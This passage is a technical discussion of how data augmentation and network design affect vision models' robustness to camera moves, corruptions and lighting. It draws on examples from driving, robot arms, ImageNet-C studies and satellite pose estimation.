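In the nuScenes test, the car also never follows its plan, so small errors cannot build up. In CARLA, Cho and colleagues had each network drive and scored it on route completion and infractions. The version without additions scored 76 out of 100 with the original cameras and averaged 48 with moved ones. VR-Drive scored 84 with the original cameras and averaged 88 with moved ones. An earlier network, TCP, did best with the original cameras, at 93, but dropped to 5 with the camera pitched by −10 degrees and to 0 with it lowered by 0.7 metres.

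These scores support the nuScenes result, and reconstruction flaws can't explain them because CARLA renders every image directly. But the scores are noisy. The test uses only a fifth of the routes in a standard set, and VR-Drive's score with moved cameras ranges from 75 to 98. It also drove better with its camera a metre too high than with the camera where it was in training, for no obvious reason.

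### Real images from another company's cars

The public driving datasets nuScenes and Waymo were recorded by different companies with cameras in different poses, though they also differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues trained their detector, DG-BEV, on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo, whose cameras have different focal lengths and angles. BEVDepth, the unmodified detector, scored 0.178 on Waymo when trained on nuScenes and 0.649 when trained on Waymo, measured by a version of the nuScenes detection score.

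The largest improvement came from accounting for focal length. Doubling the focal length doubles a car's size in the image, so a network trained with one focal length mistakes the larger car for a nearer one. DG-BEV predicts depth on a scale tied to a reference focal length, then converts it to metres using the camera's actual focal length. This change alone raised the score from 0.178 to 0.393. Warping the training images to imitate other camera angles raised it to 0.408, and a further training objective raised it to 0.415.

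Perspective augmentation accounts for 1.5 of the 23.7 points gained. Reporting only the first and last numbers would make training for new cameras appear to more than double performance. The share from perspective augmentation might have been different if Wang and colleagues had added it first. The unmodified detector was also already trained with image rotations of up to 5.4 degrees, which cover camera roll. The van company keeps the same camera and lens, so it would gain nothing from the intrinsics correction.

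The best range depended on the target. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the random pitch changes and measured average precision on Waymo and on a third dataset, Lyft. The angles are presumably in radians, which makes the largest about 2.3 degrees:

| Largest random change in pitch | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.272 | 0.242 |
| 0.01 | 0.284 | 0.260 |
| 0.02 | 0.259 | 0.293 |
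| 0.03 | 0.258 | 0.270 |
| 0.04 | 0.247 | 0.275 |

The pitch augmentation setting that helped the detector most on Lyft made it perform worse on Waymo than it did with no pitch augmentation. Wang and colleagues suggest that Lyft's cameras sit at a different height, which a change in pitch partly imitates, while Waymo's differ mainly in yaw. A developer can measure such differences on the new vehicle before choosing the range. A wide range did not hurt VR-Drive, but it may still hurt DG-BEV, whose warp is only approximate and becomes less accurate at larger angles.

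The augmented detector kept its accuracy on the cameras it was trained for, with an average precision on nuScenes of 0.337, against 0.328 for the unmodified detector. When trained on Lyft data, DG-BEV lost about 1 point on Lyft, a small loss compared with its gain of 16 points on nuScenes.

### Noisy extrinsics and networks that do without them

A knocked camera poses the opposite problem, because the system keeps using extrinsics that are no longer correct. Researchers usually test for this by leaving the images unchanged and adding random errors to the extrinsics. In one such test on nuScenes, the errors had a standard deviation of about 2 degrees in rotation and 4.5 centimetres in position. A bird's-eye-view detector trained with accurate extrinsics lost 14.3 per cent of its detection score. Training the same detector with errors only half as large as those in the test reduced the loss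 to 8.9 per cent, a reduction of a little over a third.

Percentages like these can make a weak network look good. In the same experiments, a single-frame version of the detector fell from 0.448 to 0.380, a loss of 15.2 per cent. Another version, which searched whole images instead of the areas that the extrinsics pointed to, lost only 4.0 per cent, falling from 0.404 to 0.388. The second version was clearly worse with accurate extrinsics and only slightly better with the largest errors, so a developer who expects small errors should prefer the first.

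MapLightning dispenses with extrinsics altogether. Most networks of its type use the camera geometry to fill a grid of 20,000 map cells. MapLightning instead learns 1,200 summary vectors that collect information from all the images, and draws the map from those. Zheng and colleagues added errors to the extrinsics and compared it with MapTRv2, a network that uses the grid:

| Average precision | MapTRv2, nuScenes | MapLightning, nuScenes | MapTRv2, Argoverse 2 | MapLightning, Argoverse 2 |
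|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate extrinsics | 26.7 | 35.3 | 53.1 | 63.3 |
| Largest rotation errors | 12.8 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 63.3 |
| Largest position errors | 7.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 63.3 |

The scores are constant because MapLightning never reads the extrinsics. Errors in them cannot affect it, just as a moved camera cannot affect AD-MLP. The result is useful to someone worried about wrong extrinsics in a configuration file. But if hitting a kerb moves the camera, the images change too, and this test does not change the images.

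MapLightning may do badly in that case. It learned where the road lies relative to the car from images taken with nearly fixed cameras, so the camera geometry is built into its weights. If a camera turns by two degrees, the model will probably draw the kerb in the wrong place. Recalibration can't correct that, so the developer would have to retrain the model on images from the new pose. Its higher score with accurate extrinsics is a separate advantage, which comes partly from using four frames while MapTRv2 uses one. With a single frame, it still scored 30.1 on nuScenes.

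### Robot arms and the cost to the original view

Networks that control robot arms are often even more sensitive to the camera's position, because they turn pixels directly into movements. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera, the lighting and several other conditions separately, their performance tends to drop much more when the camera moves than when the lighting changes. That ranking depends on the size of each change, and a smaller camera shift or a darker room could reverse it. The sizes can't be matched, because camera movement and brightness have no common unit.

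In a study of consistency between camera views, published in August 2026, a robot trained without augmentation succeeded in 91.1 per cent of attempts with the original camera and 16.8 per cent with a moved one. Training on data from a mixture of cameras raised success with moved cameras to 74.7 per cent but lowered success with the original camera to 78.7 per cent.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the camera moves. If the camera is out of place in a share $p$ of attempts, the success rates in per cent are

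$$91.1(1-p)+16.8\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad 78.7(1-p)+74.7\,p .$$

The two are equal at $p = 0.18$. The mixture would increase failures overall for a robot bolted to a factory bench, where the camera almost never moves, but would prevent far more failures than it causes for a robot that a different technician sets up every week.

In the same study, training on pairs of views re-rendered from the same moment raised success with moved cameras to 79.8 per cent. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises the network for responding differently to the two views, raised it to 87.2 per cent. A likely reason is that the two views differ only in the camera, so the network can learn which changes in the image to ignore. In a mixture of unrelated recordings, the camera, the objects and the arm movements all change together.

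All three methods train on moved cameras, yet the best and worst differ by 12.5 points. How the augmentation was built also made a clear difference in the *InfiNoVA* and Mobile VISTA experiments described earlier. A developer therefore cannot assume that their own version of a published method will match its gain if the two differ in even a seemingly minor step.

The van company has one advantage over the factory, which is that all its vans carry the camera at 2.0 metres, so it doesn't matter if a detector used only on vans gets worse at 1.5 metres. If the company wants a single detector for its cars and vans, it has to test both heights, because a drop like the one from 91.1 to 78.7 per cent would take a previously adequate car detector well below the 95 per cent in the claim.

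## Shifts that the augmentation does not cover

VR-Drive lost more than half of its improvement in path error when it was trained on a narrower range, even though that training still included moved cameras. Vans on the road also encounter changes that no training program included, such as fog or a wiper arm in front of the lens. Tolerance learned from altered images often fails under these changes, and it can also fail on the trained alteration if the image itself is unusual.

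### Why learned tolerance is local

A network can keep its loss on altered training images low by learning to ignore the alteration on those images and similar ones. The loss does not reward it for ignoring the same alteration on an unfamiliar image, or a different alteration on any image. The features it has learned may happen to work in both cases, but only a test can establish whether they do.

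In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested image classifiers on one-pixel shifts. The classifiers had been trained on random crops, so the training images had appeared at many positions and sizes. When the test objects were at sizes usual in training, a one-pixel shift changed the top prediction for roughly 5 to 14 per cent of images, depending on the network. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the images and placed them on a black background, the top prediction changed for 11 to 29 per cent.

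They then kept the training crops and sorted test images by their similarity to the ten nearest training images. The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the answer was close to zero for the most similar images and approached 30 per cent for the least similar. ImageNet has many near-identical compositions (almost every Tibetan terrier photo is a centred close-up of the face), and the networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in such images. Similarly, a detector trained on tilted images of people walking may cope less well with tilt when the person is on a mobility scooter.

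Later work differs on how far training can fix this. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that convolutional networks can learn to ignore position. *Lost in Translation* (2024) finds that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations.

A network that tolerates one alteration may still fail on another that looks similar. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained classifiers from scratch on distorted images in 16 categories. Uniform noise added a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turned random pixels black or white. People find the two much alike, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight kinds of image, each time leaving out one of the two noises. Both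 networks did well on the eight kinds they were trained on but scored 11 to 14 per cent on the missing noise. Guessing gives about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70.

### How close the training images have to come

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured the distance between training alterations and test alterations to try to predict which changes a network will tolerate without having been trained on them. Their test alterations came from ImageNet-C and its small-image counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C is a widely used benchmark that applies 15 synthetic corruptions (noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes) to ImageNet's test photographs.

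They first describe each transformation $t$ by its effect on an ordinary classifier. With $\hat f(x)$ for the values in the classifier's last hidden layer when it processes image $x$, they compute

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

averaged over a fixed sample of images. Two transformations are close if they push these values in the same direction by similar amounts. Motion blur, for example, is close to an augmentation that overlays several shifted copies of an image, although the two programs have nothing in common.

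The Minimal Sample Distance then compares an augmentation scheme $p_a$ with a corruption $p_c$. The program draws a large set $A$ of random augmentations from the scheme (100,000 in their experiments) and finds the one closest to the average corruption:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Mintun and colleagues measure how far a corruption is from an augmentation scheme in feature space using the scheme's nearest sample rather than its average, because a few relevant examples seem to be enough to keep error low. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture. To see how the two measures differ, suppose a scheme moves the features to (4, 0) half the time and to (0, 4) the other half, and a corruption moves them to (4, 1). The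 scheme's average is (2, 2), which is 2.2 units from the corruption, but its nearest sample is only 1 unit away.

Mintun and colleagues trained a small classifier with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic augmentation operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the classifier's error had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the distance in feature space between the augmentations and the corruption, so training with augmentations closer to a corruption generally led to lower error on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, which makes the distance a poor guide for choosing lighting augmentations. Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much between images for the feature average to represent it well.

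If closeness explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions far from that benchmark. To check, the team built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the image. They kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C and set their strengths so that a network trained with only default augmentation performed about equally well on the new set and on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the other augmentations performed.

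| Augmentation added to the default | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repainted textures) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
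| AugMix (blends of altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on ten new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about 60 per cent. Even these smaller gains depend on which corruptions are included. With two of them left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 per cent for a network trained without either augmentation. The new corruptions were not simply harder, since five networks that relied mainly on other methods for robustness did not perform consistently worse on them.

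The study also supports using a broad mixture of augmentations. A broad mixture is more likely to include an augmentation similar to a new corruption, and adding dissimilar ones did little harm.

### Whether large pretrained models escape the pattern

Large models train on web photographs, which include far more kinds of image than the training sets in these older experiments. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large web collection, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. A large model's good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect training on blurred and noisy images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

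Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare on the web, including a mosaic made of other photographs and a chequerboard of lighter and darker squares, and tested 58 models on them. The models' scores on ImageNet-C were high and similar, but their scores on the new distortions were much lower on average and varied widely. Part of that drop was deliberate, because the strongest level was set so that either people or a standard model could only guess. Still, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, which a model that had only memorised common corruptions would be unlikely to do.

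Further training on one corruption still does little for others. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, further trained a pretrained classifier on 10,000 strongly blurred images. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent, but its accuracy on noisy images hardly changed. Training on noise likewise barely changed accuracy on blurred images. The study is small, with one model and 1,000 test images, but its result matches the one from 2018.

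Familiar alterations can also reduce performance. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from companies including OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as changes in brightness and contrast, and found them generally not robust. By contrast, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes models that combine images and text as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain such corruptions, though noise, blur and snow affect the models more.

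A pretrained network is therefore a reasonable starting point for the van company, but the web probably contains few photos of streets taken through a van's windscreen at night.

### Seven kinds of shift to look for

Some shifts would reveal things that the sensor never recorded, such as a child hidden behind a parked car. Lighting can cause the same problem. If a noon photograph shows the inside of an underpass as solid black, brightening it does not reveal a person standing there, and a detector trained on the brightened image learns that a lighter underpass is empty.

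Changing an image's brightness and contrast does not add structured light, meaning light that forms shapes of its own, such as shadows and reflections. With the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow about 19 metres long. Shadows are darker in orbit than on the ground because there is no air to scatter light into them. At night, a shop window can show a clear reflection of someone standing elsewhere.

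Scene content also changes with the light. At night, drivers switch on their headlamps and fewer people walk, but darkening a daytime image changes neither. Suppose a detector always finds 95 per cent of pedestrians and draws 10 false boxes per 1,000 images. The share of its boxes that are correct would be 99.5 per cent on 1,000 day images containing 2,000 pedestrians, but only 79 per cent on 1,000 night images containing 40. Its average precision could therefore fall at night even if it recognised people equally well.

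A change in sensor hardware can affect a network even when people see no difference in the images. For example, a supplier might replace the image sensor with a newer one that has different noise and sharpening. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ramos and colleagues in which traces of the camera and its processing remained in a network's features and could outweigh the content of the picture.

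Remounting a camera can put new objects in front of it. A wiper arm 2 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres from the van's lens blurs into a band 100 pixels wide, nearly six times the width of a pedestrian 40 metres away. No image from the company's cars contains that band, so the company should photograph the view from a real van and paste the obstruction into its training images.

The effect of weather on an image often depends on distance. If fog leaves half of an object's contrast at 40 metres, it leaves about 92 per cent at 5 metres, so no single contrast setting reproduces it. The van claim is limited to dry roads, which excludes rain. But fog can form over a dry road, so the company has to either test in fog or exclude it explicitly.

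Finally, a network may have trained on two factors separately, with few or no examples of both together. If a program darkens a random tenth of 100,000 images and independently tilts a random tenth, only about 1,000 are both dark and tilted, and very few of those combine the darkest setting with the steepest angle. The claim about the van requires good performance at every angle at night, so the program should generate dark, tilted images much more often.

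### Average gains that hide losses

An augmentation can improve a network's average score while making it worse on one type of shift. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, a method called ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be difficult, cut the average error on the new corruptions from 57.7 to 53.9 per cent but raised the error on the chequerboard corruption from 49.4 to 56.9 per cent. The ANT network also had different training settings, so the noise may not be the only cause of these changes.

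Augmentation can also reduce accuracy for some classes of object. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kirichenko and others in which poorly chosen augmentation ranges had this effect, as well as evidence that classes with few training examples gain less robustness. One likely cause of the lost accuracy is an alteration that removes the feature separating two classes. For example, darkening an image may hide the thin frame of a bicycle but leave its rider visible. A detector with separate classes for cyclists and pedestrians might then learn to label both as pedestrians, because pedestrians are more common.

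An overall detection rate can hide a drop in detection of a rare class, just as it can hide poor results at night. A developer should therefore report each class separately, with enough examples to detect a drop. With only 20 cyclists, a drop from 17 detected to 13 could easily be due to chance.

False alarms for each class matter too. Geirhos and colleagues found that under strong uniform noise, one standard network called almost every image a bottle. The network would seem unaffected by noise if it were judged only by the share of bottles it found.

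### Leaving one family out

A developer can estimate how far tolerance extends to untrained alterations by leaving one family of alterations out of training and then testing on it. The developer first lists everything that might change in use, drawing on the written claim, the camera's parts list, repair records and drivers' reports. A language model can help sort the list. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to select the corruptions relevant to each of six applications, and its choices were stable over ten repetitions. But the model chose from a list prepared in advance, so this method would not reveal a factor that nobody had thought of.

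Ready-made image alterations can cover some of these shifts. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, a summary of a research paper written by the synthetic-data company Datagen, describes 20 alterations that use the shape of the scene, including cast shadows, camera flash, fog that thickens with distance, changed views and hidden objects. Datagen notes that the paper does not show whether scores on these images match scores in real conditions.

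The developer then groups the alterations by their effect on the image. Leaving motion blur out of training tests very little if the training program still overlays shifted copies of an image, which has a similar effect. The developer can find many such similarities with the Minimal Sample Distance, but has to compare the images by eye for brightness.

For each family, the test needs three networks:

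| Network | Alterations in training | Invented detection rate on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 60% |
| B | every family except noise | 66% |
| C | every family, including noise | 90% |

The share of the possible gain that network B achieves without training on noise is

$$r=\frac{B-A}{C-A}=\frac{66-60}{90-60}=0.2 .$$

Network C is necessary because a low score for B could otherwise mean that the noisy images are too hard for any network. In the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, $r$ was at most about 0.12 if we use chance performance in place of A's.

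For a fair comparison, it is especially important that networks train for the same length of time. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on two distortions often beat those trained on one, but the networks trained on two had also trained for twice as long. A network trained on a single noise for that longer time also improved.

For seven families, the company would train nine networks: one without alterations, one with all of them, and seven that each leave out a different family. Training each network three times would take 27 runs. A high $r$ for most families would be modest evidence for a grade 4 claim, which concerns unlisted shifts, but there would be only seven results, all from families that the developer was able to name. Once the developer has used those results to improve the augmentation, they no longer measure performance on unanticipated shifts. Mintun and colleagues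 therefore recommend splitting the alterations into validation and test sets, with dissimilar alterations in each.

### Building tolerance in, or correcting the image first

A network's design can provide some tolerance to image shifts. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so when an object moves, the filter responses move with it and their sum over the image stays the same, however unusual the image is. Azulay and Weiss built such a network for small images, and one-pixel shifts never changed its predictions. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, similar to that of an ordinary version.

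The guarantee depends on keeping every response, which takes too much computation for large images, so ordinary networks discard most of them. One network in the study kept about one response in 60 in each direction, so the guarantee held exactly for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Blurring the responses before discarding some of them helps, but later steps can undo the benefit. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a signal and a copy shifted by one pixel become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) after blurring and sampling, and both sum to 8. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. With small images on a black background, the predictions of networks that used blurring still changed about 15 per cent of the time.

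Other designs build in tolerance to image rotation, which corresponds to camera roll. They can't do the same for a higher camera, because the original image lacks part of what the camera would see from there. Built-in tolerance can also discard useful evidence. Pedestrians are usually upright, and a detector that treats all rotations alike can't use that cue, even if it only needs to handle two degrees of roll.

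FoCAL, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its input. It produces many versions of an image, for example with different colours or rotations, and scores how typical each one looks. The scores come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and in some experiments also from the image generator Stable Diffusion. With $E$ for the combined score, where lower means more typical, FoCAL chooses

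$$t^*=\arg\min_{t\in T}E(t(x))$$

and passes $t^*(x)$ to the network. It requires no retraining, but the developer still has to choose the set $T$ of changes to search.

FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points on colour-shifted images and 4.1 points on images with altered contrast. On selected video frames of objects from difficult angles, it raised another classifier's accuracy from 5.7 to 49.5 per cent. Much of that second gain may come from the selection, because Singhal and colleagues kept only frames on which the classifier gave the right answer a low probability. Almost any change to such frames might help, and even rotating each one at random raised accuracy to 38.8 per cent.

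Correction can also reduce accuracy on images that did not need it. On ImageNet, FoCAL raised a standard network's accuracy on randomly rotated images from 49.0 to 62.4 per cent but lowered it on upright images from 73.3 to 64.4 per cent. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 40 per cent of images come from the rotated set.

FoCAL's day and night results do not yet show a benefit for recognition. Its score ranked the day version above the night version in 91 per cent of pairs of computer-rendered street scenes, but Singhal and colleagues did not measure whether a network recognised more objects in the day versions. Using the method on a real night image would first require a program to generate the day version, which could erase a pedestrian hidden in the dark.

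FoCAL is also too slow for a moving van. Colour correction took 5.2 seconds per image on the graphics card used in the tests, without any optimisation for speed. At 50 km/h, a van travels 72 metres in that time, more than twice its stopping distance.

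## A worked case: estimating a spacecraft's pose under two kinds of light

A spacecraft sent to refuel or remove a dead satellite has to work out the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. Developers can rarely photograph the satellite up close beforehand, so they train the pose estimator on rendered images, and it first processes real images during the approach. This is an extreme case of an untested shift, but researchers can measure it on the ground by photographing a replica under artificial sunlight. The training and test images cover the same range of poses and differ only in appearance, so these tests isolate the effect of lighting much better than comparing day and night street images would.

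### Rendered training images and a real mock-up

The first public dataset for this task was SPEED, which *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes. It has 15,000 rendered images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 300 photographs of a mock-up. Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA) used it for a competition with a score that is still standard. With $\theta$ for the rotation error in radians, and $\tilde t$ and $t$ for the estimated and true positions relative to the camera, the score is

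$$S=\theta+\frac{\|\tilde t-t\|}{\|t\|}.$$

Lower scores are better. An estimate that is off by 4.6 degrees in rotation and by 2 per cent of the distance in position scores 0.10.

The organisers ranked the entries on rendered images, but those scores predicted performance on photographs poorly. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) lists both scores for the top ten. The winner scored 0.0094 on rendered images and 0.3752 on photographs, 40 times worse, and would have ranked third on photographs. The median entry scored 8.5 times worse on photographs than on rendered images.

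Its successor, *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021), tests this gap directly, with 59,960 rendered images for training and validation and two sets of photographs for testing. The 6,740 lightbox images show a half-scale mock-up under soft light from panels, which imitates sunlight reflected by the Earth. The 2,791 sunlamp images show it under a collimated lamp, whose nearly parallel rays imitate direct sunlight. One robot arm held the mock-up and another held the camera, while a tracking system recorded the true pose. The lamp was about as strong as sunlight in orbit, so results on the sunlamp images refer to light in physical units, as the van claim does.

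The sunlamp set leaves out the worst glare. Park and colleagues removed about 200 of 3,000 images, some because the editing failed and others because reflections were too strong for a person to judge the pose even roughly. They also added blur and noise to the rendered and lightbox images, but edited the sunlamp images differently.

### Augmentation with a frozen and a fine-tuned network

In a study published in November 2026, Dolgov, an independent researcher, examined which improvements on rendered images carry over to the photographs. The network is a ResNet-50, a common image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with a small added part (the head) that outputs the pose. Only the head is trained in the frozen version, while the fine-tuned version also trains the last of the classifier's four stages. Dolgov trained each version with and without photometric augmentation on 28,000 rendered satellite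 images, and used only rendered images to choose which checkpoint to keep.

The augmentation was meant to prepare the network for harsh light:

| Operation | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness | multiplied by 0.65 to 1.5 |
| Contrast | changed by up to 50% either way |
| Gamma exponent | 0.5 to 2 |
| Soft bright blob imitating sun glare, on half the images | spread of 10 to 50 pixels |
| Blur, on half the images | spread of 0.1 to 2 pixels |
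| Random noise, on half the images | standard deviation of 1% to 8% of full brightness |
| Blanked-out patch, on half the images | 2% to 6% of the image |

Each of the four combinations was run three times, each time with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The table gives mean rotation errors in radians; one radian is about 57 degrees. Random guessing would give a mean error of 2.21 radians.

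| Network and test images | No augmentation | Augmentation | Change on each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, rendered | 0.32 | 0.32 | +0.046, −0.024, −0.007 |
| Fine-tuned, lightbox | 1.17 | 0.99 | −0.183, −0.185, −0.170 |
| Fine-tuned, sunlamp | 1.53 | 1.47 | +0.116, −0.265, −0.047 |
| Frozen, rendered | 1.03 | 1.18 | +0.169, +0.161, +0.134 |
| Frozen, lightbox | 1.76 | 1.71 | −0.029, −0.012, −0.117 |
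| Frozen, sunlamp | 1.99 | 1.88 | −0.128, −0.069, −0.132 |

In the fine-tuned network, augmentation reduced the lightbox error by about 15 per cent on every seed. Its effect on sunlamp is unresolved because there are only three changes and they vary widely. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean change runs from about −0.54 to +0.41 radians, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

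With the frozen network, by contrast, augmentation helped more under sunlamp than under lightbox on every seed. Dolgov concludes that augmentation is "directional" once the network adapts, meaning that it helps only with the kind of light it imitates. The evidence for a difference between the two lights is weaker than that for the lightbox gain, because on the second seed augmentation of the fine-tuned network reduced error more under sunlamp than under lightbox.

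Fine-tuning reduced the error more than augmentation did, from 1.76 to 1.17 on lightbox and from 1.99 to 1.53 on sunlamp. An earlier change to the frozen network used seven times as many training images and gave the head richer input. It cut the error on rendered images from 1.65 to 1.03, but the sunlamp error only from 2.04 to 1.99. A developer who looked only at rendered images would have expected both changes to help in real light.

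All of these networks perform poorly. Even the best sunlamp result has an average error of 84 degrees, and Dolgov calls the estimator a diagnostic baseline, unfit for navigation. The study is a single-author preprint about one network and one satellite, with images reduced from 1,920 × 1,200 pixels to 512 × 320. Dolgov has published the code and the prediction for every image, so others can check the figures.

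### A proposed mechanism and the predictions that failed

Dolgov's explanation is that changing brightness and contrast and adding a soft blob of glare vary the light smoothly, as the light panels do, whereas the lamp produces sharp highlights on foil and metal, hard shadow edges and clipped pixels. The fine-tuned network would then adapt to images more like the lightbox set than the sunlamp set.

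Part of this adaptation could occur through batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. For an incoming signal $z$, it computes

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In the fine-tuned stage, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the augmented satellite images. The frozen network keeps the values from ImageNet.

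To check the resemblance, Dolgov compared how often each brightness level occurs in each image set. The distance between two sets is the share of pixels whose brightness would have to change to make the distributions match. The augmented images are closer to lightbox (0.63) than to sunlamp (0.80), which fits the explanation, but augmentation reduced these distances only slightly, from 0.68 and 0.83. A similar comparison of edge strength contradicts the explanation, because augmentation increased the distance to lightbox from 0.07 to 0.29, yet the network improved on lightbox. Dark background fills most of each frame, so statistics for the satellite alone might look different.

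Dolgov preregistered the experiments added after peer review, recording each prediction and a rule for judging it before opening the results. One prediction was that blur and noise made the sunlamp results worse. The rule was to keep that claim only if removing them lowered the sunlamp error on all three seeds. The error changed by −0.184, +0.006 and −0.117, so Dolgov demoted the claim to a hypothesis. Removing the glare blob as well gave changes of −0.202, +0.083 and −0.045.

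Even the largest of these changes may have little to do with blur or glare. The new runs used a different computer, and when Dolgov repeated the full augmentation on it with the first seed, the sunlamp error fell by 0.142. Compared with that repeat, removing blur and noise lowered the first seed's error by only 0.042.

Dolgov also predicted that sunlamp images would clip more often than the augmented ones and would contain more sharp edges. Sunlamp images did clip more often, with 2.8 per cent of pixels clipped compared with 2.0 per cent in the augmented images. The prediction about edges was wrong, because only 2.0 per cent of sunlamp pixels lie on an edge, compared with 6.6 per cent for lightbox.

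Park and colleagues added blur and noise to the lightbox photographs, so augmentation with blur and noise may also help there because it imitates this editing instead of the light. Removing both augmentations raised the lightbox error on all three seeds, though by only 0.004 on one. The preregistration doesn't cover this question or the main comparison of the fine-tuned networks, which came before it. It is also recorded only by timestamps in Dolgov's own repository, not in an independent registry.

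### Stronger networks and more varied appearance

More accurate networks show that augmentation can help greatly under the sun lamp. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation across domain gap*, present SPNv2, a network that estimates the pose directly, locates known points on the satellite, and separates the satellite from the background. Training one set of internal features for all these tasks is meant to make the features depend on the satellite's shape instead of details of the rendering. Park and D'Amico added augmentations one at a time and measured the rotation error of the pose calculated from the located points:

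| Augmentation in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, blur and noise | 21.0° | 60.5° |
| Also blanked-out patches | 20.7° | 74.3° |
| Also sun flare | 8.6° | 27.0° |
| Also style augmentation | 6.4° | 10.9° |

These averages leave out estimates that placed the satellite outside the camera's field of view, which affected at most 60 images in any cell. The flare and the blanked-out patches fall on the satellite itself, imitating glare and deep shadow that hide parts of it. Style augmentation uses a second network to repaint the image with random textures and contrasts while keeping the satellite's shape.

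The last step cut the sunlamp error by 60 per cent, but, as with DG-BEV, its share of the gain might have been different if the steps had come in another order. Park and D'Amico do not report how much these figures vary between runs. Training on additional tasks also helped. With all the augmentations, the sunlamp error of the direct pose output was 34.9 degrees when the network trained on that task alone and 12.4 degrees when it trained on the other tasks as well.

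Style augmentation helped much less with an older network, KRN, whose only task is to locate points on the satellite. In tests by Park and colleagues, it reduced KRN's sunlamp error from 81 to 63 degrees. When they instead trained KRN on labelled sunlamp photographs, its error on other photographs from the same set was about 5 degrees, so the photographs contain enough information for a good estimate. As in Dolgov's experiment, the benefit of an augmentation depended heavily on the network being trained.

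A more recent method changes the satellite's appearance in three dimensions. In *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026) fit a neural radiance field to 400 labelled photographs of the mock-up in diffuse light. The field stores the satellite's shape separately from its colour and describes each photograph's lighting with a list of numbers. Mixing these lists produces new lighting, and adding noise to the weights of the colour part produces new surface colours. Neither changes the shape, so the pose labels stay correct. The team rendered 48,000 new poses with 64 appearances each and trained SPNv2 on the resulting images.

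The scores below combine rotation and position errors:

| Training images for SPNv2 | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| 400 photographs, new viewpoints only | 0.168 | 0.529 |
| 400 photographs, new viewpoints and lighting | 0.141 | 0.396 |
| 400 photographs, new viewpoints and colours | 0.144 | 0.276 |
| 400 photographs, new viewpoints, lighting and colours | 0.109 | 0.191 |
| 48,000 rendered images | 0.193 | 0.295 |
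| 48,000 rendered images, with new lighting and colours | 0.155 | 0.183 |

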